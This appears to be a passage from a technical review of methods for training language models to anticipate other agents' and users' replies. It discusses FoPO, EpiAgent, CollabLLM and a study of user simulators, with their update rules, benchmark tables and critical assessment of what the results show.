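Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to build foresight into the training rule. Their method, Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), extends a standard policy gradient method called PPO. One network with parameters $\theta$ plays both sides, and agent 1's objective is

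$$O^1(\theta,\, \theta + \Delta\theta), \qquad \Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} O^2(\theta, \theta_2)\Big|_{\theta_2 = \theta}$$

$O^1$ and $O^2$ are the two players' PPO objectives. The first argument controls agent 1 and the second its counterpart. As in LOLA, agent 1 looks one update ahead. But FoPO uses one shared network and builds the second derivative in LOLA's update from first derivatives, which makes the method computationally practical for a language model.

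Working through the update for a single exchange shows what looking ahead adds. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the factors by which training has changed the probability of agent 1's message and of the reply. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be how much better than average the outcome was for each player. If we ignore PPO's limit on large changes and a term that keeps the model close to its earlier version, the researchers' derivation gives

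$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha A_1\left(1 + \eta\,\rho_1 A_2 \lVert\nabla\rho_2\rVert^2\right)\nabla\rho_1$$

The second term in the brackets is a correction to the ordinary update. It changes how strongly the model learns from a message, depending on how the game turned out for the other player. When both players do well or badly together, successes count for more and failures for less, and the opposite happens when one wins at the other's expense. The calculation uses the other player's actual reply and doesn't require the model to compare possible replies.

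The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B on two games. In the cooperative game, a speaker names one feature of a target object per turn and a listener narrows down a shared list. In one example, three of the objects are circles, one of which is rough. If the speaker says "circle", the listener can rule out the rough one, because a speaker who meant it would have done better to say "rough". In the competitive game, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, while the defender tries to guess it.

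Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated 15,000 dialogues from the cooperative game and 32,000 from the competitive one, all written by other language models. The cooperative dialogues followed a strategy that the researchers calculated in advance, so the models could have learned from them to take the other player's reasoning into account.

The researchers then tested the models on seven unfamiliar games from a collection called γ-Bench. The averages below for the untrained models are recalculated from the individual game scores, because the paper's averages don't match those scores.

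| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Imitation only | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Imitation, then FoPO | 60.1 | 64.3 |

FoPO beat PPO by 3.4 points with Llama and 2.2 with Qwen. Wang and colleagues also trained models on 20 Questions, in which one player asks yes-or-no questions and the other only answers them. In that game, FoPO beat PPO by 0.7 points with Llama and again by 2.2 with Qwen. They take this as a sign that foresight training generalises to other kinds of task. The result could equally mean that the correction improves training for reasons that have little to do with foresight.

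In the two original games, the researchers also paired models trained by different methods, and the FoPO models did better than the others. The improvement therefore extends to other partners and games, although the partners had started from the same models and dialogues. Like LOLA, FoPO accounts for the counterpart's next update only during training. The finished model has no added step for predicting replies, and the researchers didn't test whether it predicts them internally.

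### EpiAgent: guessing the opponent's type

*EpiAgent* (2026) gives the model a separate step for thinking about its opponent. On each turn, the model writes down a guess about the opponent's type, such as "patient" or "urgent", and then uses the guess to choose an action. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by self-play on price bargaining and a five-round version of Kuhn poker. Each player had a hidden type that stayed the same throughout the game.

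The model learns to make better guesses by predicting replies. After it has made a guess $\hat{z}$ and taken an action $a$, the training program checks how likely the opponent's actual reply $b$ was under that guess:

$$r_{\text{guess}} = \log p(b \mid h, a, \hat{z})$$

where $h$ is everything the model knew before acting. The same language model calculates this probability. A guess of "urgent" earns more reward if the opponent then makes a large concession that would be surprising from a patient one. Training switches every ten updates between improving the guesses and improving the actions.

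This prediction depends on the agent's own action, as response anticipation requires. But the program calculates it after the model has acted, and uses it only to train the guesses. During play, the model predicts the opponent's type and chooses an action without first predicting how the opponent would reply to each option. The model already has a prompt for predicting replies, so the researchers could have had it compare the predicted replies before choosing.

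They did test whether the guesses matter, by replacing the trained model's guesses with a random type or the true one. The opponent was the original model, prompted to reason before acting. In bargaining, the reward is 0 for the worst price a player should accept and 1 for its target price. In poker, it is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Guess supplied | Bargaining, buyer | Bargaining, seller | Poker, going second | Poker, going first |
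|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random type | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| Model's own guess | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True type | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

The model's own guesses helped in all four roles, though only slightly for the seller, and the true type helped more. This is good evidence that the model uses its estimate of the opponent when it acts. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not run a comparable test on their cooking agent.

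Training the model on its guesses also improved its results. Its average reward against five opponents was 0.321 as a seller and 0.091 when going first in poker, compared with 0.204 and 0.031 for a version that made guesses but wasn't trained on them. The advantage held against most of the opponents, including some that used other methods and had played no part in training. But the opponents all ran on the same base model, and their types came from the same short lists, which the prompts describe. A person who bargains in some other way would be a harder test.

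### Rewards from a simulated conversation

An assistant's reward can also depend on how a person replies. Standard training from human feedback scores each response by itself, which favours answering immediately even if the request is unclear. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a response by simulating the conversation that might follow. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the response, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is

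$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

$R$ scores the whole conversation. It rises with success at the task and with another language model's rating of how engaging the assistant is, and it falls with the amount of text the user has to read and write. The researchers produce the continuations by prompting GPT-4o-mini to play the user, usually for only a few turns to save computing time.

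Suppose a user asks for an article about optimism without mentioning its tone. If the assistant writes a draft immediately, the user may need four more exchanges to correct it, for a total of five. If the assistant asks about the tone first, its first draft may be right, for a total of two. A reward for the next response alone favours the immediate draft, while a reward for the whole conversation can favour the question.

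The best version trained from Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on mathematics conversations from 11.0% to 16.5%, while prompting the original model to ask questions raised it to 12.5%. On document writing, rewards based on simulated future turns worked better than a reward that combined the same components but scored only the current response. This is good evidence that the simulated replies helped.

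The simulated tests used the same kind of artificial user as training, so the study with people was a harder test. Among 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the new training increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. The training therefore helped real users as well as simulated ones, at least for this task.

The training program anticipates responses in the full sense, since it simulates how the user would reply to each candidate message and rewards the better ones. The finished assistant no longer has the simulator. It may have learned to predict what a question will achieve, or it may just have learned to ask when a request is vague. Researchers could test this with a vague request from a user who has already said they have no preference about tone. An assistant that predicted the user's reply would have little reason to ask about tone.

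### When simulated users reply unlike people

A language model playing a user tends to be too cooperative and to write tidier messages than real people do. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this matters by training assistants from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that differed only in their simulated user. One simulator was a larger model prompted to play a user, and the other was the same larger model further trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

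In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original assistant only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points). They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the original 58.1% of the time and to the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time (both ±3.8 points). Carroll and colleagues had found something similar in Overcooked, where agents trained with a model of human play did better with people than agents trained by self-play.

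CollabLLM's simulator was also a role-playing model, yet its assistant did better with real people. The two studies used different models and tasks, and CollabLLM's prompt told the simulator to copy the user's earlier style and behave like a typical user. Such details of the simulator's setup seem to matter. In Suh and colleagues' tests on a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the plainest role-playing simulator beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. This rose to 61.3% when the simulated conversations began with a real user's message and the simulator had a personality to play. The simulator trained on real messages still produced the best assistant, at 68.4%.

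Making the role-playing model larger brought no clear improvement, which suggests that a more capable model doesn't necessarily play a user more realistically. But a larger version of the simulator trained on human messages raised the figure to 75.0%.

The researchers also paired the assistants with simulators they hadn't trained with. The assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the realistic simulator, but the assistant trained with the realistic simulator also did well with role-playing ones. We would expect this if the assistants had learned habits suited to their training partners. But assistants that predicted replies from experience with unrealistic users would fail in the same way, so we can't tell from this test whether the assistants relied on habits or predictions.
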